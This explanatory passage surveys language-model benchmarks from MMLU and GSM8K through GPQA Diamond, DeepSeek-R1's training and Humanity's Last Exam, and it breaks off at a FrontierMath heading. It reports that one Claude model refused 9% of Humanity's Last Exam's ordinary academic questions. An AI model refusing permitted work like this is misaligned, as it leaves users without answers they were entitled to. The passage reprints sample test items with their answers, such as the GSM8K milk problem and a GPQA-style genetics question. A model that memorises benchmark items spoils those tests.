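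Model size alone does not explain the rise in scores. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, but DeepMind trained it on much more text. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in much the same way as GPT-3 had been tested, with five solved questions in the prompt and no fine-tuning on MMLU, and it scored 86.4%. With about 14,000 test questions, the standard error is 0.3 points, so GPT-4 was measurably below the 89.8% estimated for experts. But the expert figure is partly guesswork, so the gap is weak evidence that GPT-4 did worse than experts.

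The best models have scored above 90% on MMLU since 2024, and some of the answers still marked wrong are due to errors in the answer key. To keep the test useful, *MMLU-Pro* (2024) removed easy questions, added harder ones and gave most questions ten options, which lowers the expected score from guessing to about 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored almost 89% on MMLU, got 72.6% on the new version. By the end of 2025 the best models scored about 90% there too, so in 2026 neither version distinguishes well between them.

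### Word problems and written steps

The GPT-3 suite tested arithmetic mostly as bare calculations. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems in which a model first has to work out which calculations to do. They paid people to write the problems. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

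In one problem, Mrs. Lim's cows gave 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning and 82 in the evening. This morning they gave 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. She sold some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn?

- This morning's milk: 68 − 18 = 50 gallons
- All the milk: 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons
- Milk sold: 200 − 24 = 176 gallons
- Earnings: 176 × $3.50 = $616

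A model that has to answer at once must produce "616" without writing down 50, 200 or 176, as with GPT-3's sums in brackets, and it does only a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it writes the steps, each line is a short sum, and the model can read the result when it calculates the next line. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on GSM8K and got 20.6% with written steps, but only 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer alone.

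This explains why chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 18% to 57%, and why Wei and colleagues saw little or no gain on single-step problems. Asking the model for only an equation before the answer also helped little on GSM8K, which suggests that turning the word problem into mathematics was a large part of the difficulty. Wei and colleagues also read 50 wrong solutions from LaMDA, another Google model. In 46% of them, the reasoning was almost right, with a calculation slip or one missing step. The others had major errors in understanding or logic. Small slips matter because a model that gets each of four steps right 90% of the time solves the whole problem only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time.

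Another way to catch mistakes is to generate many solutions and choose among them. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct, then sampled 100 solutions per problem and kept the one it rated highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. They estimated that without such methods, a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3. GPT-4 scored 92% in 2023, although OpenAI had included some of GSM8K's training problems in its training data. That December, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported more than 80% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a verifier. GPT-3.5, a much larger model, had generated the problems and code solutions used to fine-tune the smaller one.

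GSM8K's answer key has errors too. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contained serious errors, but the solution to one of the three examples they printed is wrong. Guests at a party drink 9, 8 and 5 of 36 sodas, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds an unexplained 3 to the number of sodas drunk and gets 11.

MATH, also from 2021, is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected its 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and presented them in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. One of the easier problems asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose if he has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. He can choose two yellows (1 way) or two different colours out of four (6 ways), for a total of 7. Answers are scored by exact match, after allowing for equivalent ways of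 writing the same number.

The first models tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students each tried 20 of the problems, with an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, or 90%. The medallist's result is often cited as the expert score on MATH, but with only 20 problems, its 95% Wilson interval is 70% to 97%.

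When Hendrycks and colleagues had models write a solution before the answer, accuracy fell. The largest model they fine-tuned had 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues later found that chain-of-thought prompting improved performance only in models with around 100 billion parameters, because smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps.

Hendrycks and colleagues also estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. Two of their results are enough to reproduce the estimate. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.28 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, which gives about 10³⁵ parameters. They correctly concluded that progress would need new methods.

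The new methods arrived within 16 months. On 30 June 2022 Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, scored 50.3% on MATH. Google built Minerva by training PaLM further on mathematical and scientific text, and prompted it to write out its reasoning. Minerva also solved each problem many times, and Google took the most common answer. Steinhardt attributes almost 17 points of the score to this step. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 94.8% on a sample of 500 MATH problems. School and competition problems with known answers have since become much less interesting as tests of frontier models. *CrowdMath* (2026) describes a move to research-level datasets and presents a collection of mathematicians' discussions of open problems.

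### BIG-bench and professional exams

MMLU covers many subjects in a single format, whereas BIG-bench, which Google and several hundred outside contributors released in June 2022, covers many kinds of task. Its 204 tasks include guessing a film from emojis, finding checkmate in one move and working out the rules of an unfamiliar language. In October 2022, Google researchers picked out 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. With chain-of-thought prompting, a model beat that average on 17 of them. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its results for GPT-4 because parts of the benchmark had accidentally got into the training data.

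OpenAI emphasized exams that people take in its technical report on GPT-4 (March 2023). The report covers several dozen of them and compares GPT-4's results with those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. On multiple-choice sections, the model being tested was given a few solved questions and wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. People graded the essays.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's percentile among test-takers |
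|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for US lawyers | 213 / 400 | 298 / 400 | about 90th |
| LSAT, for entry to law school | 149 / 180 | 163 / 180 | about 88th |
| GRE verbal, for entry to graduate school | 154 / 170 | 169 / 170 | about 99th |
| GRE quantitative | 147 / 170 | 163 / 170 | about 80th |
| AP English Literature, taken in high school | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics competition | 36 / 150 | 30 / 150 | 6th–12th |

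A percentile depends on who else took the exam. Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024) showed that GPT-4's reported 90th percentile on the bar exam came from a comparison with February candidates, many of whom were retaking the exam after failing in July. Among first-time takers, he estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Its score of 298 was still a comfortable pass in every US jurisdiction that uses the exam.

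GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, but it scored 30 points on the AMC 10, a math competition for 15-year-olds, which is no better than chance. The AMC 10 has 25 questions with five options each and gives 6 points for a right answer, so blind guessing also earns 30 points on average. Leaving every question blank earns 37.5, because each unanswered question gets 1.5 points. Later systems improved quickly, and in July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

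### What forecasters expected

Lukas Finnveden made one of the first careful forecasts in December 2020, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He rescaled the scores of the eight GPT-3 models so that guessing counted as 0 and the best achievable score as 1. He plotted them against how well each model predicted ordinary text, which improves steadily as developers use more computing power for training. Most scores rose smoothly, so he could extend the lines, but accuracy on arithmetic stayed low until the largest models.

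Finnveden estimated that near-best scores on most of these tests would require at least a thousandfold increase in training compute. GPT-4 reached such scores on some of them with a much smaller increase. On HellaSwag, for example, where a model chooses the most sensible ending to a description of an everyday scene, GPT-3 scored 79.3% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4 used less than 100 times as much training compute as GPT-3. One reason GPT-4 needed less than projected is that Finnveden assumed models would still be trained the way GPT-3 was, and DeepMind found in 2022 that the same compute goes further with a smaller model and more text. *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2023) added the newer models to his graphs.

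In August 2021, Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Forecasters predicted the best scores on MATH and MMLU at the end of June in each of the next four years. A year later he registered his own forecasts, so both his and theirs can be compared with the 2023 results.

| Test and date | Hypermind's forecast (%) | Steinhardt's forecast (%) | Best score (%) |
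|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7 | – | 50.3 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1 | – | 67.5 |
| MATH, June 2023 | 64.1 | 73 | 69.6 |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5 | 82 | 86.4 |

Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that both 2022 results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. He had thought the forecasters too optimistic because they expected MATH scores to pass 50% by 2025. The contest's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, which made some forecasts look overconfident. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a MATH forecast without that limit, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

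The MATH forecast was too low partly because Google published Minerva's score on the day the 2022 question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters were wrong to expect gradual improvement on a test that few people had yet tried to beat, because one project could combine several known methods and gain more than 40 points at once.

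Timing does not explain why the MMLU forecasts were too low. Gopher passed the June 2022 forecast of 57.1% more than six months early. In July 2022, Hypermind's forecast for the following June was 72.5%, but published results already suggested a higher score. Chinchilla held the overall record at 67.5%, but on the 19 science and mathematics subjects it scored 54.9% and Minerva scored 75.0%. Steinhardt calculated that a model combining the strengths of both would score (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points above Chinchilla, or 74.2%.

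Steinhardt's own forecasts came closer, and so did those on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reviewed his reasoning and found that he had listed most of the sources of improvement on MATH but forgotten that developers would train new models on more data as well as make them larger. He also found that generalist forecasters in a separate tournament had done worse than AI specialists. In the tournament's first round, around July 2022, the generalists gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, apparently unaware that Minerva had already scored 50.3%.

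The contest banned calculators because a short program can solve many competition problems by trying every possible number. A version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH in August 2023, but that result would not have qualified under this rule.

In July 2022, Metaculus forecasters also predicted scores for June 2025, with medians of 88% on MATH and 93% on MMLU. The MATH forecast was again too low, since o1 passed it nine months early. The MMLU forecast was about right. The best scores were in the low 90s, and faulty questions in the test left little room for higher ones.

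## What made graduate-level science questions hard, and how did models come to answer them?

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The questions are "Google-proof" in the sense that capable people from outside the field mostly got them wrong even when they could search the web. David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released GPQA in November 2023, eight months after OpenAI announced GPT-4's result on the bar exam. The team came from New York University, Anthropic and Meta, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. One member, Samuel Bowman, had helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE.

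### Questions that a supervisor cannot check

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, but raters who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one may reward answers that merely sound right. Rein and colleagues built GPQA for research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods that researchers have proposed. In debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that false claims are easier to refute than to defend. In critique, a model points out possible flaws in a solution. To test either method, researchers must know the answer themselves, but the judge must be unable to work it out or look it up.

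Many earlier experiments created this knowledge gap artificially by asking the judge about a story that only the debating models could read in full. Recchia and colleagues doubt that success there carries over to problems that are hard in themselves. A judge can search the whole web for the answer to a GPQA question and still not know it. Non-experts scored 34% on the test and experts 65%. If non-experts scored 50% after watching a debate, it would have closed about half the difference in scores, while a score below 34% would mean the debaters had misled them.

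Developers soon used GPQA mainly to rank models. Epoch AI (2024) launched its public collection of benchmark results that November with only two tests, a subset of GPQA and the hardest problems from MATH.

### Writing and checking the questions

Experts who had a PhD in the field, or were working towards one, wrote GPQA's questions. Two other experts in the field then tried each question, as did three skilled non-experts with unrestricted use of the web. The non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, according to Rein and colleagues. Three such attempts at each of 448 questions add up to more than 670 hours of work, which helps to explain why GPQA is so much smaller than MMLU, whose questions came from free websites.

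A question of this type might concern mouse genetics. The gene Igf2 promotes growth before birth. A dwarf male with one working and one disabled copy of Igf2 mates with a female who has two working copies. A randomly chosen son and daughter of this pair then mate. What share of their offspring should be dwarfs? (A) 1/16 (B) 1/4 (C) 7/16 (D) 1/2.

The answer depends on a fact the question leaves out. In nearly all its tissues, a mouse uses only the copy of Igf2 from its father, because the copy from its mother is switched off. The dwarf male passes his disabled copy to the son with probability 1/2, and a son who has it passes it on with probability 1/2, which gives 1/4. The daughter's genes make no difference, because her offspring will not use the copy they get from her.

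Each wrong option follows from a reasonable mistake. The son and the daughter each pass on a disabled copy with probability 1/4. Someone who thinks that a dwarf needs two disabled copies will calculate 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Someone who thinks that one disabled copy from either parent is enough will calculate 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. Someone who stops one generation early will answer 1/2. A web search would find the fact about Igf2, but the searcher has to suspect that it matters and then work out its effect over two generations. Many GPQA questions need more specialised knowledge than this.

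Plausible wrong options can mislead strong models too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identified six GPQA questions on which weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models tended to choose the same plausible option, which the answer key marks as wrong.

### The Diamond subset

Most published GPQA scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI, a question qualified if the expert validators answered it correctly and no more than one of the three non-experts did.

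The condition on experts checks the question itself. Two people guessing on a four-option question would both choose the listed answer only one time in 16, so when both experts choose it, that answer is probably right and the question clearly worded.

Requiring that at most one of three non-experts answer correctly removes questions that a good search can solve. If each non-expert has a 90% chance of finding the answer, the probability of meeting this condition is 0.1³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.028, so only about 3% of such questions would remain. If all three are guessing, the probability is 0.75³ + 3 × 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.84. Diamond, which Artificial Analysis calls the most challenging part of GPQA, is the hardest part only for non-experts, since experts found it easier than the rest.

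### Four human baselines

Evaluators often mix up the human scores on GPQA, because they come from different people and different sets of questions.

| Who took the test | Questions | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with web access | Full set | 34 |
| Expert validators | Full set | 65 |
| Expert validators | Diamond | 81.2 |
| Experts with PhDs, recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | just under 70 |

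Artificial Analysis gives the 65% and 34% as scores on Diamond. The 34% cannot be right, because Diamond includes only questions that at most one non-expert in three answered correctly, which limits the non-experts' score to 33.3%.

The 81.2% figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It would be 100% if both experts had answered every Diamond question correctly, so Rein and colleagues presumably also accepted some questions that an expert first answered wrongly before agreeing with the question writer's explanation. The selection still inflates the score, because an expert's correct guess helped to keep a question in the set, while a slip on an easy question may have helped to remove it. A new group of equally good experts would probably do worse on the same 198 questions.

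In 2024, OpenAI tested a new group of experts to compare with its model o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 77.3% on Diamond and was the first model to beat human experts on it. The experts scored just under 70%, according to a news report that Human Progress reposted. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page of test code and results hosted by the UK government, lists an expert baseline of 69.7% and credits it to the original paper, but the number fits OpenAI's group much better.

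The date at which models overtook experts depends on which experts are the baseline. o1 outscored OpenAI's group in September 2024, but no model outscored the original validators until OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 87.7% in late 2024. OpenAI's comparison is fairer in one respect, since its experts had played no part in choosing the questions. But in its announcement OpenAI did not say how many experts took part, how long they had or how closely their specialities matched the questions. The gap between o1 and the experts was also only about 15 questions, slightly less than the 8.7 percentage points needed for significance at the usual 95% level if only the two overall scores are known.

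By the end of 2025 the best models scored about 93%, well above either baseline. OpenAI cautioned that o1's result meant only that it was better than people with PhDs at some problems they would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable in every respect.

### From 39% to 96% in three years

| Date | Model | Score (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 39 | Rein and colleagues |
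| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 50.3 | Vals AI |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 77.3 | OpenAI |
| Late 2024 | o3 (OpenAI) | 87.7 | Stanford HAI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 91.7 | Vals AI |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 95.5 | Vals AI |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.3 | Artificial Analysis |

Vals AI measured o1 at 73.2% and o3 at 84.1%, both about 4 points below the scores in the table, so small differences between rows from different evaluators mean little.

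The largest jump came with o1, which scored 27 points higher than the score OpenAI measured for GPT-4o. Some scientists also noticed a difference outside the test. Andrew White, a chemist at the non-profit FutureHouse, said in the report reposted by Human Progress that chatbots had generally not improved at supporting scientific work in the year and a half after GPT-4, but that the o1 series had changed this.

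Scores have risen more slowly since o1, which at 77% left only 23 points to gain. GPT-6 Astra misses about seven of the 198 questions, about a sixth as many as o1 did.

High scores no longer require a very large model either. Vals AI measured a score of 88.9% for Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, less than a sixth as many as GPT-3.

### How training on final answers produced longer reasoning

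Earlier models wrote a chain of thought because a prompt asked for one, and they had learned to do so by imitating human writing, which usually leaves out false starts and checking. A reasoning model such as o1 instead learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI described its method only in outline, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

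DeepSeek started with a model trained only to continue text and gave it problems with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics problems with a single numerical result or programming tasks with test cases. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, each with reasoning followed by an answer. The program rewarded attempts for a correct final answer and for following the required layout, but not for the quality of the reasoning.

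The training method then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If attempt i earned the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.6. Training changes the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, with a limit on how much the model can change in one step. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about solving the problem, so the method needs problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

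The model learned to reason at length without being told to. Attempts in which it checked a result or tried a second approach were presumably correct more often, so training made such behaviour more common. Its average response grew steadily longer, and it wrote hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. At one point it began to use the word "wait" much more often when rechecking its work. Its accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

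This first model, R1-Zero, scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 59.1%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore made a second version, training it first on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. At that stage it scored 66.1%, and further training brought the released model, R1, to 71.5%. The difference between R1-Zero and R1 is small enough to be noise on 198 questions. The drop to 66.1% is probably real, and DeepSeek attributes the loss of reasoning ability at that stage to the small number of examples.

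### What the longer reasoning added

A model that writes more uses more computing power per question, but an older model can also use more by answering many times. OpenAI had GPT-4o answer each Diamond question 64 times and took the most common answer. This raised its score from 50.6% to 56.1%, which closed a small part of its 27-point gap with o1. The same method added less than a point to o1's score, so when o1 was wrong, it usually gave the same wrong answer repeatedly.

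The gains also differed by subject:

| Subject | GPT-4o (%) | o1 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5 | 92.8 | 33.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2 | 64.7 | 24.5 |
| Biology | 61.6 | 69.2 | 7.6 |

These scores are consistent with the overall scores only if Diamond has about 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology. The gain in biology is then between one and two questions, too few to show any improvement, while the gain in physics is about 29. Physics problems often require a long calculation in which one mistake makes the answer wrong, so checking each step should help most there. Longer reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, which may be why o1 still missed a third of the chemistry questions.

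Vals AI tested several models both with and without extended reasoning. It prompted them to reason step by step in both cases, so the table compares an ordinary chain of thought with a longer one.

| Model | Score without extended reasoning (%) | Score with it (%) | Tokens per question, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 62.1 | 85.4 | 2,900 and 6,800 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 67.4 | 75.3 | 1,800 and 13,600 |
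| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 79.6 | 85.9 | 2,000 and 10,500 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 76.3 | 80.3 | 2,500 and 9,400 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, September 2025 (Google) | 81.6 | 76.5 | 6,400 and 6,300 |

Four of the five models scored 4 to 23 points higher with extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower, but it wrote about as much with the setting on as with it off, so it was probably reasoning at length in both cases.

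A test run with the wrong setting can make a strong model score like one from two years earlier. In December 2025, Inspect Evals recorded 65.2% for GPT-5.1, which Vals AI measured at 86.6%. Under Inspect Evals's example prompt, the model must reply with only a letter. GPT-5.1 most likely did little or no reasoning before answering, since it finished all 198 questions in about two minutes, while Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes and scored 92.9%.

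Longer reasoning does not explain all the progress since 2024. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.6% without extended reasoning, which was higher than o1's score with it. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best models of 2026, scored 95.2% using about 4,800 tokens per question, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet used nearly three times as many and scored 75.3%. Newer models may know more science, or they may waste fewer steps, but a test that records only the chosen letter cannot distinguish between these explanations.

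### SuperGPQA: 285 fields

GPQA covers three sciences and has few questions. In February 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and several partners released a much larger test, *SuperGPQA*. It has 26,529 questions in 285 fields, including agriculture, law and military science, with at least 50 in each field. Most questions have ten options, so guessing gives a score of about 10%. Science, engineering and medicine still make up 77% of the test.

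SuperGPQA was built quite differently from GPQA. Experts selected existing problems, preferably worked examples from textbooks, and students at leading Chinese universities turned them into multiple-choice questions. The team had several models answer the questions. When models chose the same wrong option, experts reviewed the question with web access, typically for more than 30 minutes. The team also removed some questions that were easy for models. It did not measure how well non-experts could answer the questions with a search engine, so SuperGPQA is not "Google-proof" in the sense that GPQA is.

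The team wasted much of its early budget on questions that students had collected, which experts found too easy or unreliable. It also found that some exercise websites had wrong solutions. Models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini often reproduced both the faulty steps and the wrong answers, which strongly suggests that the pages were in their training data.

DeepSeek-R1 had the best score at release, 61.8%, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 47.4%. The 14-point gap is close to the 12-point gap between the same two models on GPQA Diamond. With so many questions, the standard error is only 0.3 points, so the 14-point gap is much firmer evidence than the GPQA Diamond gap that reasoning training helps with science and other specialist questions.

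SuperGPQA was harder than GPQA Diamond, but by less than the raw scores suggest. On a scale where guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100, R1 scored about 57 on SuperGPQA and 62 on GPQA Diamond.

### Retirement

Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models, though it does not say when it decided to. When it last updated its results, on 1 September 2026, 26 models had scored above 90%, and the top ten were within five questions of one another.

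OpenAI called for harder tests in late 2025, when GPT-5.2 scored 92% on Diamond, and introduced its own science benchmark, FrontierScience. Artificial Analysis was still running Diamond on new models, including GPT-6 Astra, in autumn 2026.

The test also remains useful in research that needs models to make mistakes. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) used it with older or smaller models, such as Llama 3 70B, to study whether software can detect faulty reasoning. Recchia and colleagues included Diamond questions in a collection of correct and flawed solutions for research on scalable oversight, the purpose Rein and colleagues had written the questions for.

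## Which tests tried to reach the edge of expert knowledge, and how long did they last?

By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 had outscored both groups of experts on GPQA Diamond, and several teams were building tests with harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam covers more than 100 academic subjects, FrontierMath covers research-level mathematics, and CritPt contains physics problems modelled on real research. Like the older tests, all three use questions with short answers that software can check.

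### Humanity's Last Exam

Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on MMLU, got the idea for a harder test from a conversation with Elon Musk. According to Fortune (2025), Musk thought MMLU's questions were at undergraduate level and wanted ones that a world-class expert could answer. Hendrycks's organisation, the non-profit Center for AI Safety, built the test with Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

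Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* from nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. To attract good questions, they offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Many of the other questions need very narrow knowledge. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail muscles supports. Another gives a verse of a psalm in Hebrew and asks which syllables end in a consonant according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest need an exact answer. About 14% include an image.

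Contributors had to try each question on several frontier models before submitting it. A question went forward only if the models failed to solve it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. About 6,000 candidates remained after reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements, and the organisers and other experts chose the final set from these. They published 2,500 questions and kept others private to check whether a model did suspiciously well on the public ones.

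### The side effects of adversarial filtering

HLE's model check is adversarial filtering, the method used to build ARC's Challenge set. It guarantees that models have room to improve on a new test, but it also affects what their scores mean.

The first scores on HLE were low, at 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, partly because the test was built from questions that models had failed. The scores were not zero because a model's answers vary between runs. A model that can solve a question one time in five will usually fail it during filtering but may solve it during the test. Phan and colleagues therefore warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

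Filtering also puts the models used as filters at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models can each solve half of the questions, but not the same half. If the organisers remove every question the first model can solve, it will score about zero on the rest, while the second may still score well. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the effect is smaller in practice, but a newer model can still gain a few points on an older one just because it wasn't used as a filter.

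Faulty questions also pass the filter more easily than sound ones. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys. Models that answered these correctly would be marked wrong, so all 2,100 could pass and make up 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The reviewers would then have to find them in subjects that few people know well. Later audits found that many errors remained.

### Confidence and accuracy

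Phan and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was in its answer, from 0% to 100%. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. To measure the mismatch, evaluators sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

calibration error = √( Σ (n_g / n) × (accuracy_g − confidence_g)² )

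where n is the number of answers, n_g is the number in group g, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 60 answers and gets half of them right, and gives 50% confidence to another 40 and gets 30% of them right. The gaps are 40 and 20 points, and the calibration error is √(0.6 × 40² + 0.4 × 20²) ≈ 33 points.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*, gives these results:

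| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 2.7 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 4.1 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 4.6 | 88 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 8.0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek R1, text-only questions | 8.5 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 21.6 | 72 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 25.3 | 50 |

GPT-4o's calibration error of 89 points means that its stated confidence was typically about 90%, while almost all its answers were wrong. Phan and colleagues see such errors as a sign that models make up answers when they should indicate uncertainty.

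Filtering probably exaggerates the problem, however. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence should get about 800 right. If the organisers keep only the 200 questions it got wrong, it will show 80% confidence and 0% accuracy on those questions. GPT-5's lower error may reflect better calibration, but the filtering should also have affected GPT-5 less because the model came out afterwards.

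The *Nature* paper also reports that accuracy rose with the length of a model's output up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell. Longer reasoning may have made the answers worse, or models may have written most on the questions they found hardest.

### HLE scores with and without tools

Evaluators differ in whether they let models search the web and run code during the test, and in whether they use all 2,500 questions or leave out those with images. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes published rankings for often mixing scores from the full set with scores from the text-only questions.

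The results below come from four sources. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page uses only the exam's 2,158 text-only questions. An online summary of Anthropic's tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its competitors. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists a score that the Chinese developer Moonshot published for its own model in October 2026.

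| Model | Questions | Tools | Score (%) | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Text only | No | 54.9 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Text only | No | 55.5 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Full set | No | 56.8 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Full set | Yes | 64.7 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Not stated | Yes | 57.2 | OpenAI |
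| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Not stated | Yes | 63.8 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Not stated | Yes | 65.0 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Full set | Yes | 70.0 | Moonshot |

Tools added about 8 points to Claude Mythos Preview's score, more than the gap between many competing models. When both had tools, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-6 Astra by almost 7 points on HLE. A reader who ignored the test conditions might compare Astra's 57.2% with Fable 5's 55.5% and conclude that Astra was slightly better.

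Another difficulty is that the questions are public, and a model with web search can find sites that discuss the answers. Anthropic blocked the known ones. It also had another model read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if Claude had found it on such a site. LLM Reference does not record how Moonshot ran its test, so it is hard to say how much of Kimi's 5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 comes from the model.

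Refusals can also affect scores. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 9% of HLE's questions and scored 53%. The 55.5% in the table includes answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to questions that Claude Fable 5 refused.

Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* puts human experts' scores at around 90% in their own fields. Like the expert estimate for MMLU, this figure refers to a different specialist for each subject.

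### FrontierMath

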